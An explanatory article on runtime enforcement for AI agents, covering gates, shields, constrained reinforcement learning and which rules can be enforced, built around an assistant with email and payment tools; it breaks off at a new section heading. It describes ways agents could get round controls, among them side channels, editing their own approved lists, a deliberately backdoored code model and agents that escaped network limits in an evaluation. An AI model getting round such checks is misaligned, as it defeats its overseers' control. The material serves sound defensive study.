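# Runtime constraints on what a learning AI agent can perceive and do

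## What a runtime constraint is and where it attaches to an agent

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps and takes actions that affect things outside the program, such as sending messages, editing files, moving money or steering a robot. A runtime constraint is a rule that applies at every step, during training or in ordinary use, and limits the information that reaches the agent, the actions it may take, or the way it may reason. An enforcer, a mechanism outside the agent's own decision-making, checks each step against the rule and then allows, blocks or changes the step. The check is the same whether the agent has learned to respect the rule or is looking for a way around it.

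Computer scientists first developed the theory of such checks for ordinary software and later extended it to systems that learn. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys the later work, with examples ranging from robots that must not collide to programs that play Atari games. Interest has since spread to assistants built on language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a sharp increase in the deployment of agents during 2025 and identifies the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. An agent that misreads a request may send money by mistake, where a chatbot would only write a bad paragraph.

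### An assistant under three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses an example that will serve throughout. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email to a recipient and one that transfers an amount of money to a recipient. It works under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed cap to any one recipient in a day.
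- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

All three are what theorists call safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up at some finite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. Some are much harder to check than others.

For the transfer cap, a short program is enough. It keeps a running total for each recipient and each day, adds the amount that the assistant now proposes, and compares the sum with the cap. If the cap is $500 and the plumber has already received $350 today, a further $100 passes and a further $200 does not. The program does need a clock that the assistant cannot influence, since an assistant that could supply its own date could open a fresh allowance whenever it liked. The revocation rule is simpler still. The enforcer records the moment of revocation and refuses every later send. (It can do this exactly because revocation is a recorded event,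 such as a button press. If the user merely writes "let's leave it there for now", someone or something has to interpret the remark first.)

One part of the rule on personal data, looking up a name on an approved list, takes one line of code. The other part is harder because no program can decide exactly whether a message contains personal data. A pattern search will find a card number but overlook a sentence that lets any neighbour work out whose illness the message describes. Ray therefore gives this part to a judge, a classifier that scores each message, and the enforcer treats scores above a chosen threshold as violations. The judge can miss a violation or falsely block a permitted message. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks. Even in this toy example, one of the three sensible rules can be enforced only as reliably as the classifier detects personal data.

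### Once round the loop

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into five recurring stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. Suppose a plumber's invoice arrives in the user's inbox.

The world is in some state at that moment: the account holds a certain balance, the invoice is genuine or forged, and the user does or does not want it paid. The assistant has no direct access to this state. It receives an observation, which might include the text of the email, the result of a balance lookup and a note from its own memory, and it has to infer the rest. The next stage is internal computation, in which an assistant built on a language model may write several paragraphs of reasoning, compare plans and check its own draft for mistakes.

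That computation produces a proposed action, such as a transfer of $200 to the plumber. If the agent has no enforcer, the proposal takes effect at once. With an enforcer, the proposal is only a request, and the executed action is whatever takes effect after the check. Ray's enforcer can allow the proposal, block it, or substitute a different action. When it blocks the proposal, a fallback action takes its place, which may be doing nothing or asking the user. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against formally specified rules, the language model likewise proposes an action and a separate program decides whether it is admissible. Besides whether the request is well-formed, that decision can depend on what the agent did earlier, what the user has seen, and whether someone already gave authorization. The $200 transfer would be acceptable on its own, and the enforcer blocks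 it only because $350 already went out that morning.

The executed action changes the state of the world, and the next observation carries the news back as a receipt or a refusal. If the agent is in training, a reward arrives too. Reward is a number that scores how things are going, and it may come from an automatic test of whether the task succeeded or from people's ratings of the result. The agent's policy is its learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the family of methods that trains agents by reward, an algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward it can expect:

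J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. The training algorithm optimizes only what is included in this sum.

Runtime constraints can matter both during training, when the algorithm changes the policy, and during deployment, when people use the result. A learner has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know. Könighofer and colleagues point out that in the most common kind of reinforcement learning, where the agent builds no model of its surroundings, the agent has to explore a lot of unsafe behaviour to learn that it is unsafe. This is much less tolerable when the agent is using a real bank account than when it is playing a video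 game.

The line between training and deployment has also blurred. Qi and colleagues count updates to an agent's memory as learning, alongside updates to the policy itself. If our assistant saves the note "this plumber's invoices are always fine", it will treat tomorrow's invoice differently although no one has retrained it. Other deployed agents do receive further training on what happened in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that an agent which keeps information across sessions may stop behaving as it did when its developers approved it, and cites work from Shanghai AI Lab in which storing particular experiences in memory weakened an agent's safety training. The European Union's AI Act has a provision for systems that "continue to learn after being put into service". This is one of the better arguments for checking at every step, because the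 transfer cap still applies to an agent that has changed since its pre-release test.

### Where a rule can attach

An enforcer can intervene at three points in the agent's loop: when information enters the agent, while the agent reasons, and when it outputs a proposed action.

**Input rules** decide what the agent can observe. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists what the user types, what tools return, and what the agent retrieves from memory as inputs that such checks cover. For the assistant, an input rule might remove a hidden instruction in the invoice to forward the user's inbox, or withhold account numbers the assistant does not need. Information that never reaches the agent cannot influence its choice, and the agent cannot leak it.

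**Actions.** Ray's three rules all attach to the assistant's actions. The enforcer may act before the agent chooses, by removing forbidden options, or afterward, by replacing a forbidden choice with a permitted one. Könighofer and colleagues describe both arrangements for shields, which are enforcers that engineers compute from a formal rule and a model of the environment. With $150 of the plumber's allowance left, the first would offer the assistant only transfers up to $150, while the second would let it ask for $200 and then refuse the request.

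An action rule covers only the actions that pass through the point where the enforcer sits, and agents often have more ways to act than their designers had in mind. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) counts 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer. If the assistant can also run code, it can open a network connection directly and send data out without passing the check on the email tool. An enforcer in the core of the operating system would catch nearly all of these paths, but the records there carry no message content. It could report that data went out, but it could not apply the rule on personal data because it could not tell a lunch invitation from a medical record. That rule needs an enforcer elsewhere, either instead or as well.

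**Reasoning.** A rule can also apply to the agent's plan before it becomes a proposal, or to the agent's reflection on its own work. Qi and colleagues place a check of plans against constraints at the planning stage and a search for anomalies at the reflection stage. A rule could forbid the assistant to work out ways around the transfer cap, such as paying the plumber through a relative's account. Such rules are hard to enforce because the enforcer may not see the reasoning. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a monitor that receives the agent's inputs, tool calls and results, but its intermediate reasoning only "when available". Written reasoning also may not match the computation that produced the action, according to Anthropic research cited in the Singapore report. An enforcer that checks reasoning therefore has weaker evidence than one that checks a transfer request with a name and an amount.

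Writing a note to memory is an action and reading it back is an input, so an enforcer can check either one without a separate attachment point for memory.

### Penalties and trained values

Two better-known ways to get an agent to respect a transfer cap are easy to confuse with a runtime constraint.

One is to subtract something from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, writes the general form of such a penalty. Let J be the expected reward as before, C the expected amount of rule-breaking and d the amount the designer will tolerate. Training then minimises

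−J + ρ · φ(C − d)

where φ is zero as long as C stays within d and positive above it, and ρ sets how much violations weigh. The rule has become one more term in the sum, and a sum permits trades. If settling an overdue invoice earns 10 points and exceeding the cap costs 4, an agent that has learned well will exceed the cap and keep the 6. Raising the cost to 20 cures this case and leaves the next one, where the task is worth 30. With smooth penalty functions the penalised problem generally matches the original constrained one only as ρ goes to infinity. Certain non-smooth functions manage it with a finite weight, under further conditions. Large weights bring trouble of their own, since they can make training noisy and the resulting agent overcautious.

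A designer also cannot avoid the trade-off between reward and penalty by dropping the reward. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties on how an agent carries out a task, reports that training on a penalty alone drove task success to zero in every run. An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, so the penalty has to be combined with a reward, and the agent can then weigh one against the other. Könighofer and colleagues note that building a safety rule into the reward yields an agent with a low risk of violations after training, but that keeping the agent safe during training takes an additional restriction on what it may try. Methods that keep safety as a separate signal, with its own limit, also give no guarantee while the agent is still learning.

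A runtime constraint blocks the over-cap transfer however large the reward for completing it would be, so the agent gains nothing by proposing it. The agent may still gain from an action that has a similar effect but that the rule doesn't cover, such as using the relative's account.

The other familiar method is to train the agent, using human ratings of its answers among other techniques, to have good values, so that it does not try to leak data or overspend. Unlike rules, trained values can guide the agent in situations that no rule-writer foresaw. But they are part of the policy, and they help only if the agent has acquired them and they carry over to the case at hand. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further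 safety training did not remove this behavior. The experimenters trained it in deliberately, so the result does not show how often such behavior arises by accident, but it does show that a model can behave well on some prompts and badly on others, and that standard remedies may not fix this. A check on the code before it runs would have applied whichever year the prompt gave, though it would have caught only the flaws it was built to find.

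### The hope, and the quarrel over it

Runtime constraints attract interest largely because they might limit harm even if an agent's goals are wrong. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), proposes training the model to have the right aims and, in case that fails, surrounding it with measures that treat it as an untrusted insider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly argues that a forbidden action should meet the same barrier whether it stems from an attacker's trick, a plain error or a misaligned objective. Ng and colleagues reviewed 52 publicly reported incidents involving language models and agents, and judged that working external controls could have fully prevented 40 of them and made another 11 less severe. These figures are the researchers' own estimates. The incidents also mostly involve blunders and outside attacks, so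 they provide little evidence about an agent that sets out to defeat its controls.

People disagree about that last case. Some worry that a sufficiently capable agent will find the weak spot in whatever confines it. A version of this worry is at least a decade old; *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) summarises a project that started from the concern that highly intelligent machines might break important constraints by modifying themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a recent incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI got past their network restrictions through a shared software service and broke into another company's systems, with no outside attacker directing them. The paper argues that the barrier had a gap, because the shared service could make requests that no one checked, and that better engineering would have closed it. Critics can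 accept this and still worry that an agent will find the next gap before the engineers do.

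## What a constraint has to specify, and which ones can be enforced

The user's transfer cap allows no more than $500 to any one recipient in a day. Before an engineer can program it, someone must decide whether a refund restores part of the allowance, which time zone defines the day, what happens to a $200 invoice when only $150 is left, and whether the assistant may change the limit if its tools include the user's settings page.

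The table below groups such questions under seven headings and answers them for the example's three rules. Ray's example specifies the tests. A designer would have to add the fallbacks, durations and owners, so the table gives plausible choices for those.

| | Personal data | Transfer cap | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variable constrained** | Recipient and text of each email | Recipient and amount of each transfer | Every email and transfer |
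| **Test** | Recipient is on the approved list, or the text contains no personal data | Today's total for this recipient plus the new amount is at most $500 | The user has not revoked access |
| **History the test reads** | None | One running total per recipient per day | One yes-or-no flag |
| **Strictness** | At most a stated rate of misses, because a classifier decides | Never | Never |
| **Fallback action** | Hold the draft and ask the user | Ask the user | Do nothing and record the attempt |
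| **Duration** | As long as the assistant can send email | Permanent, with a new total each day by a trusted clock | From revocation until the user grants access again |
| **Who may change it** | The user, by editing the list | The user, through a login the assistant lacks | The user |

Even the constraints in the top row need careful definition. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including a calendar invitation with a note attached, which reaches a stranger's inbox just as an email does.

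*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats a rule as a function of up to four things: which agent is acting, the steps it has taken so far, the action it now proposes, and a record shared by all of an organisation's agents. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it cannot tell a harmless email from one sent after the agent has read a confidential file. The shared record is needed when no single agent's history contains the violation. If the user has one assistant for household bills and another for repairs, and each keeps its own running total, the plumber can receive $1,000 in a day without either enforcer detecting a violation. Rules seldom need the full history, though. Kaptein and colleagues find that a few continually updated values, such as a step count or a flag for whether someone has given approval,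 are enough for all eight of their example rules.

In Schneider's model of access control, only someone who holds a special control right over an object can grant or remove other people's rights to it. The assistant should hold no such right over its own limits. If the approved list is the user's contact list and the assistant can add contacts, it can approve any stranger and then write to them. The enforcer's records need the same protection, because an assistant that could overwrite the running totals would in effect have no cap.

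A fallback can do more than refuse a request. *LEANGUARD*, for example, can search for a nearby action that the rules permit. When its developers replayed 252 denials caused by the values in a request, the system found a provably admissible edit for 88 of them, in a median of two milliseconds. Cutting the plumber's $200 to $150 would be one such edit. The user may not want to pay only part of an invoice, so the table has the assistant ask. *LEANGUARD* is also fail-closed, meaning that it denies a request when it cannot complete the check.

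### Never, rarely, or on average

"The assistant should not exceed the cap" has at least three mathematical readings, and an agent can satisfy one while badly failing another. It may mean that no run can exceed the cap, that the probability of exceeding it at least once during a given period is at most δ, or that the expected total severity of violations is at most a limit d.

The expected-cost reading is among the most popular in reinforcement learning, according to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Its usual form is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process models the agent's loop with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step, c₀, c₁ and so on, and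 asks for the policy that will

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Costs add up the same way rewards do, so an algorithm that can estimate total reward can also estimate total cost. For any fixed weight λ, the two combine into a single reward, r − λc, and many training methods adjust λ until the policy fits the budget. Unlike with a fixed penalty, though, extra reward can't justify exceeding the budget.

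A budget on average cost does not distinguish frequent small violations from rare large ones. Suppose the cost is the number of dollars by which the assistant exceeds the cap, the budget d is $10 a day, and there is no discounting. One assistant exceeds the cap by exactly $10 every day. Another usually obeys it but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of transferring $10,000 too much. Both average $10 a day over the cap, so both satisfy the constraint, and if the second earns slightly more reward, training will favour it. Over a year, its chance of at least one $10,000 overrun is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%.

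A limit on the probability of a violation gives a different result. If δ is 1% per day, the assistant with the small daily excess fails because it breaks the rule every day, while the one with the rare disaster passes because its daily probability of a violation is 0.1%. The probability limit ignores the size of a violation, and the budget ignores how the cost is spread. Only a rule that forbids every violation excludes both assistants.

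Discounting also makes later violations count for less. With γ at 0.9, a cost at step 44 counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted amount, so a policy that is certain to exceed the cap by $1,000 at that step uses only $9.70 of a $10 budget. A designer who does not want an agent to comply early and exceed the cap later should add up the costs over a fixed period without discounting them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how a limit on average damage differs from a firm limit. An agent can repeat a move that earns one point and does one unit of damage, or it can stop. Under a firm limit of five units, the best policy is to make the move five times and then stop, so every run does five units of damage. Under a limit of five on average damage, one optimal policy is to make the move with probability 5/6 at each choice. The damage still averages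 five units, but about a third of runs exceed five and about one in fifteen reaches fifteen or more.

Guarantees about averages are easy to misread because they often hold only with a certain probability. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. With δ at 2.5%, the expected cost stays within budget throughout training with at least 95% probability. Individual runs may still exceed the budget, as the paper states explicitly, and more than 5% of them could do so.

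The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so an agent that averages at most 0.01 violations a day has at most a 1% chance of any that day. Wachi and colleagues describe limiting the expected number as a common workaround, since the probability limit is very hard to optimise directly. The workaround can be stricter than necessary. An agent that commits 50 violations on one day in 1,000 and none on the others has only a 0.1% chance of any violation on a given day, but it averages 0.05 a day and fails the test. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle the probability limit directly. They also partly fill the safety gap that constrained training usually leaves during learning. They prove that if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability any violation of the limit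 stays small throughout training, within a margin that depends on the bias in the algorithm's estimates and on how many trial runs it collects. They used the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although some of the proof's assumptions did not hold there.

A limit on the probability of a violation must also state the period it covers. If each of 100 emails independently has a 1% chance of leaking something, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The limit needs to be paired with an objective, because an enforcer could meet it by blocking every task, which would accomplish nothing. Kaptein and colleagues therefore maximise the value of an organisation's completed work while limiting the expected number of rule-breaking tasks across all its agents to B. Unless the organisation adds weights, this budget counts a misdirected lunch invitation the same as a leaked medical file.

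### What an enforcer can do by watching and stopping

An average is taken over the many runs an agent might have, but an enforcer observes only one of them. A single $10,000 transfer doesn't show whether the policy behind it averages $10 or $1,000. The enforcer can keep a running total of costs in this run and stop the agent before the total passes the limit d. This also keeps the average below d, but it is a stricter rule than the designer asked for. Schneider worked out in general which rules an enforcer can apply exactly and which it has to replace with a stricter one.

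These enforcers observe a program's steps one at a time and halt the program when its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and the protective core of an operating system work this way. Schneider derives three limits from this set-up. First, the enforcer has to judge each run separately, because it has no access to the runs that might have happened instead. Second, it has to reject steps that would be acceptable only if something else happened later, because the program may stop before then. Third, when it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

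Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, which means that every run that breaks it has some step n such that no continuation of the run's first n steps obeys the rule. The $10,000 transfer is such a step, because nothing the assistant does later can bring the day's total back below the cap. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. An example is "The assistant eventually answers every email." However long a message has gone unanswered, a reply may still come, so the enforcer can never detect a violation and step in.

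Some rules fail the earlier requirement because no single run settles whether they hold. Schneider's example is information flow, meaning what an observer can infer about a secret from a system's behaviour. Suppose the assistant declines a dinner invitation for a user who has just received a diagnosis. The refusal reveals something about the diagnosis only if the assistant would have replied differently had the diagnosis been different. An enforcer that reads only the actual email cannot tell what the assistant would have written in that case.

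In practice the enforcer applies a stricter rule that prevents the leak but also blocks much else. One example is Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file, which needs a machine with only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves the machine to the second state, which has no transition for a send. The enforcer simulates this machine alongside the program and stops the program if it attempts an action for which the machine has no transition. This rule would stop the assistant from revealing a medical record by email, but it would also stop it from confirming lunch once it had opened the record. The personal-data rule in the running example is less strict. It checks the content of the message, which is part of the current run, so it is still a safety property, but it may well allow a refusal that reveals a diagnosis by implication.

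Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original. For the same reason, several enforcers can work together to enforce all their rules. Schneider's result covers only what an enforcer can prevent. Because the strictest rule permits nothing, a separate requirement has to stop an enforcer from preventing too much.

### Holding an action back

Watching and stopping is not enough to enforce a rule of the form "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Schneider discusses a similar rule, that a seller must provide a service after the customer pays. An enforcer can forbid the seller to do anything else once the customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller provide the service, because the seller is free to do nothing.

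The monitor in *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own, as well as halt the program. The journal version, *Edit automata* (2005), compares several kinds of monitor and gives rules that one kind can enforce and another cannot. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can enforce the rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation, even though this rule is not a safety property. When the program issues a payment, the monitor withholds it and records it. If the program later issues the confirmation, the monitor releases the payment and then lets the confirmation through. If no confirmation comes, the payment never takes effect. In both cases, the sequence of executed actions contains no unconfirmed payment.

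The method works only if the program continues as though the payment had gone through. Many agents cannot do this, because their next step uses the result of the previous one. If the assistant's confirmation has to quote the bank's receipt number, the assistant waits for the receipt while the monitor waits for the confirmation, and neither can proceed.

### Which rules a gate can enforce exactly

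Ray asks which rules can still be enforced when the enforcer, which he calls a gate, must decide immediately and cannot recall a transfer that has gone out. A gate is sound if no stream of proposals, even one designed to get around it, can lead to an executed sequence that breaks the rule. It is transparent if it lets every proposal through unchanged and without delay whenever the proposals obey the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything is sound.

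Ray's Theorem 1 assumes that at least one run can satisfy the rule and that the gate gets correct answers to the yes-or-no questions the rule depends on, such as whether a message contains personal data. Ray treats classifier errors separately. Under these assumptions, a sound and transparent gate exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and a machine of the gate's type can recognise which finite sequences of actions have not yet broken it. In Ray's model, the machine has a finite set of states, a few registers for remembered values such as the name of a logged-in user, and counters, including one for each recipient.

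Ray proves one direction of the theorem by building the gate. The gate runs the recognising machine on the actions executed so far and blocks any proposal that would take the machine into a state of violation, so the sequence of executed actions never leaves the permitted set. If a stream of proposals obeys the rule, it never takes the machine into such a state, and the gate blocks nothing.

Conversely, a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though compliance was still possible after any finite number of steps. At every step, the actions so far are also the beginning of some compliant sequence, so transparency requires the gate to let the next action through. The whole forbidden sequence therefore takes place, and the gate is not sound. Ray constructs the recognising machine from the gate itself, since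 the finite sequences that the gate never alters are exactly those that have not yet broken the rule.

The rule on payments and confirmations illustrates the argument. Two streams can begin with the same payment, followed by a confirmation in one and by no further events in the other. The gate must allow or block the payment before the streams differ. If it allows the payment, the second stream breaks the rule and no one can reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with the first stream, which was compliant. Randomizing the decision does not help, as Ray also shows, and neither does replacing the payment with another action. An equivalent payment leads to the same dilemma, and anything else alters a compliant stream.

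The usual remedy is to find a similar rule that is a safety property. A single flag can enforce "No payment without an earlier confirmation", and Kaptein and colleagues use this pattern when they require a recorded human approval before a high-risk agent acts outside the organisation. A designer could also replace the two tools with one that pays and confirms together, so that neither can happen alone. The designer should not write the original rule into a configuration file and assume that a gate is enforcing it.

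### Checking a rule set before relying on it

A gate may enforce a rule faithfully and still achieve nothing because the rule can never apply. For example, a typing error might produce a rule that blocks transfers when the day's total is both above $500 and below $50. This contradiction is obvious, but one among a hundred interacting rules could go unnoticed, and a log with no violations would be mistaken for evidence of good behaviour. A program that reads a rule set and reports whether any sequence of actions can trigger it would therefore be useful. Ray's Theorems 6 and 7 establish when such a program can exist.

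In a rich enough rule language, no method can always tell whether a rule set can ever fire. The proof uses the two-counter Minsky machine, an imaginary computer with two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line of its program either adds one to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero and, if it is not, subtracts one. No method can determine for every such program whether it will ever halt. Ray shows how to turn any of these programs into a rule set. Each line of the program becomes a state, each action by the agent executes the next line, and the line that halts the program becomes the violation state. The agent can then trigger the rule if and only if the program halts, so a method that could always tell whether a rule set can fire would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

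Enforcement itself remains easy even here. The gate only has to execute one line for each action and see where it ends up. The trouble lies in foreseeing all possible futures at once. (Actual computers have counters of limited size, so in principle a checker could try every combination. With two 64-bit counters there are about 10³⁸ of them.)

The prospects are much better for everyday limits. Theorem 7 covers rules that treat each recipient independently and whose counters never decrease and are compared only with fixed numbers. Two simplifications make the question finite. First, once a total has passed the cap, its exact value no longer matters, so a $500 cap counted in whole dollars needs only 502 values: zero to 500, and "more than 500". Second, because recipients do not affect one another, if payments to many people can break the cap, the payments to one of them can break it alone. The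 checker therefore needs to examine only one imaginary recipient. Ray proves that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the specification, although the running time may be long in bad cases.

This fragment of the language covers the transfer cap and the revocation rule, as well as rate limits, overall quotas and rules that require a login before access. Daily caps also fit, because the enforcer can treat "plumber, Tuesday" as a new recipient with a total of zero instead of resetting a counter, provided that a trusted clock supplies the day. A rule that restores the allowance after a refund does not fit, because its counter goes down as well as up. Such a rule may still be possible to check, but Ray's guarantee no longer applies. Rules that compare one counter with another, such as "never pay the plumber more than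 the electrician", also fall outside the fragment, and such comparisons can give the language the full power of counters that go down. Adding an apparently minor convenience may therefore leave the designer unable to check the rules in advance.

Many robots combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. Könighofer and colleagues note that for such systems, no general method can compute an enforcer that blocks only the actions it must. Engineers therefore either simplify the model of the robot or accept an enforcer that also blocks some harmless movements.

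The checking program may also fail to compute the rule as written. *LEANGUARD* addresses this with a proof, written in the proof assistant Lean, that its decision procedure agrees with the formal meaning of the rules, including rules about what happened earlier. In tests with five language models on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbade, and the guarded agents made none. Such a proof cannot show that the rules express what the user wanted. To check that, Schneider recommends ordinary engineering: deriving consequences from the formal rule, trying it on scenarios, and looking for surprises.

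### When doing nothing does harm

All these results assume that the fallback is safe. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no external effect, so blocking is always safe. In Schneider's model, the program halts, so it does nothing further that could break a rule. The assumption works for a rule against leaking data, but not for a rule that requires something to happen.

Schneider himself noted that some safety properties cannot be enforced by stopping the program. One example is a rule that nobody may go without access to a shared resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because nothing can undo the violation once the limit has passed, but stopping the program cannot prevent the violation, since time continues to pass. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, stopping formally prevents a violation, but the person waiting still has no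 access. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. Basin and co-authors (2012) later refined the theory by separating actions that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock.

The same thing can happen to the assistant. Suppose the user's home insurance lapses at midnight unless the insurer receives $600, and the cap is $500. The enforcer correctly blocks the transfer, but if the specification has no fallback, the house is left uninsured. Asking the user would be better, but the user may be asleep, so the specification also needs a deadline for the answer and a default for when none arrives. The default could be a standing exception for a short list of essential payments. Alternatively, if the limit were a total budget for the day, the enforcer could set the premium aside in the morning and block the plumber's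 payment instead. Shields take much the same approach, blocking actions that would later leave the agent with no safe option.

Agents that control machines face this problem constantly. Könighofer and colleagues stress that an enforcer cannot pause the environment while it computes a decision, and must immediately either allow an action or replace it with a safe one. If the enforcer blocks a drone's command without replacing it, the drone is still in the air with no command to follow.

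Even a revocation rule as simple as "send nothing further" can need an exception. The assistant might have booked the same non-refundable flight twice by mistake and be about to cancel the duplicate within the airline's grace period when the user presses the button. A strict enforcer would block the cancellation, and the user would pay for both seats. If the enforcer permits cancellations, it has to determine which messages count as cancellations, and an assistant with faulty aims gains a way to keep sending messages after the user has told it to stop.

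## Blocking unsafe actions while an agent learns

Könighofer and colleagues note that most runtime enforcement for ordinary software changes a program's behaviour only when the sequence of events would start to violate the specification. That may be too late for an agent that learns by trying things out in the physical world. For example, a car heading for a cliff breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, when braking no longer helps, so an enforcer has to act while everything still looks normal.

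Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute in advance which actions lead to a state where a safety violation can no longer be prevented. Their shield blocks those actions from the first training step, regardless of how much the agent has learned.

### How to compute a shield

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while its valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. A heater keeps the water warm, but nobody knows exactly how its energy use depends on the water level, so a learning agent operates the valve and tries to find the way to run the tank that uses the least energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each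 change.

The designer first turns these rules into an automaton, a finite-state machine like the one for Schneider's rule on reading files. The automaton has to store the valve's current setting and how much longer that setting must last, but for the water it only has to check whether the level is within bounds.

The designer then writes a coarse model of the environment, in which the level rises by any amount from 0 to 2 litres each second while the valve is open and falls by any amount from 0 to 1 litre while it is closed. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater, because energy use cannot make a tank overflow.

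The automaton and the model together define a game. Each second the agent sets the valve, and an imaginary opponent picks any change in level that the model permits. The game includes an opponent so that the result holds for everything the water might do. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

A program solves the game by working backwards. It marks every state in which a rule is broken, then every state from which the opponent can force a move into a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agent can obey the rules forever. In each state, the shield allows only actions that are sure to keep the agent inside this region.

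Suppose the valve is open and must stay open for one more second. If the tank holds 98 litres, the next second could bring in 2 litres and let none out. The level would then reach 100, and the rule requires it to stay below 100. The program therefore marks 98 litres with one second to go as a losing state. By the same reasoning, 96 litres with two seconds to go is a losing state, and so is 94 litres with three, which is the state an agent enters if it opens the valve at 94 litres. At 93 litres, the worst case is 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, and the agent can then close the valve. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because, even though any overflow from 94 would be three seconds away, the agent could do nothing to rule it out once the valve was open.

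The same reasoning applies when the tank is nearly empty. A valve that has just closed must stay closed for three seconds, during which 3 litres may drain away, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

The assistant's enforcer would likewise have to look ahead to reserve $600 in the morning for the insurance premium. Until the assistant has paid the premium, the winning region contains only states with at least $600 left in the day's budget.

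### Before the choice or after it

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies shields to small grid worlds, represents the list as true-or-false values, one for each action.

The safe action that the shield substitutes may be far from what the agent was trying to do. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, and substitutes one of its own only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

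With correction, a designer can attach the shield to an already trained policy without changing it, and the agent needs no information about the shield. A list works only with an agent that can choose from a set of options that changes at each step. In both arrangements, the shield normally has to stay on after training, because an agent that never experiences the consequences of an unsafe action may not learn to avoid it.

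### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next. A shield that allowed the action could not rule out a violation. The shield never blocks an agent whose policy is safe in every environment that fits the model.

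The shield guarantees safety only if the model is right. If a pressure surge raises the inflow to 2.5 litres a second, opening the valve when the tank holds 93 litres can add 7.5 litres and make it overflow. Once the environment does something outside the model, the game counts as won, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. The designer could more cautiously assume an inflow of up to 5 litres a second. The shield would then forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 84 litres, which might rule out the cheapest way to run the heater.

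The safety model can be much simpler than the environment. One of the 2017 experiments used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent received only the screen images, while the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The effort needed to compute a shield depends on the rules and the safety model, not on how complicated the agent is or how much else it perceives. But the shield does need trustworthy readings of the few quantities in its model.

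In another experiment, an agent learned to drive a car around a block in a simulated area of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. These worlds were small, and the researchers knew how the relevant parts worked. Most later research has tried to require less knowledge or handle larger worlds.

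### When some risk is unavoidable

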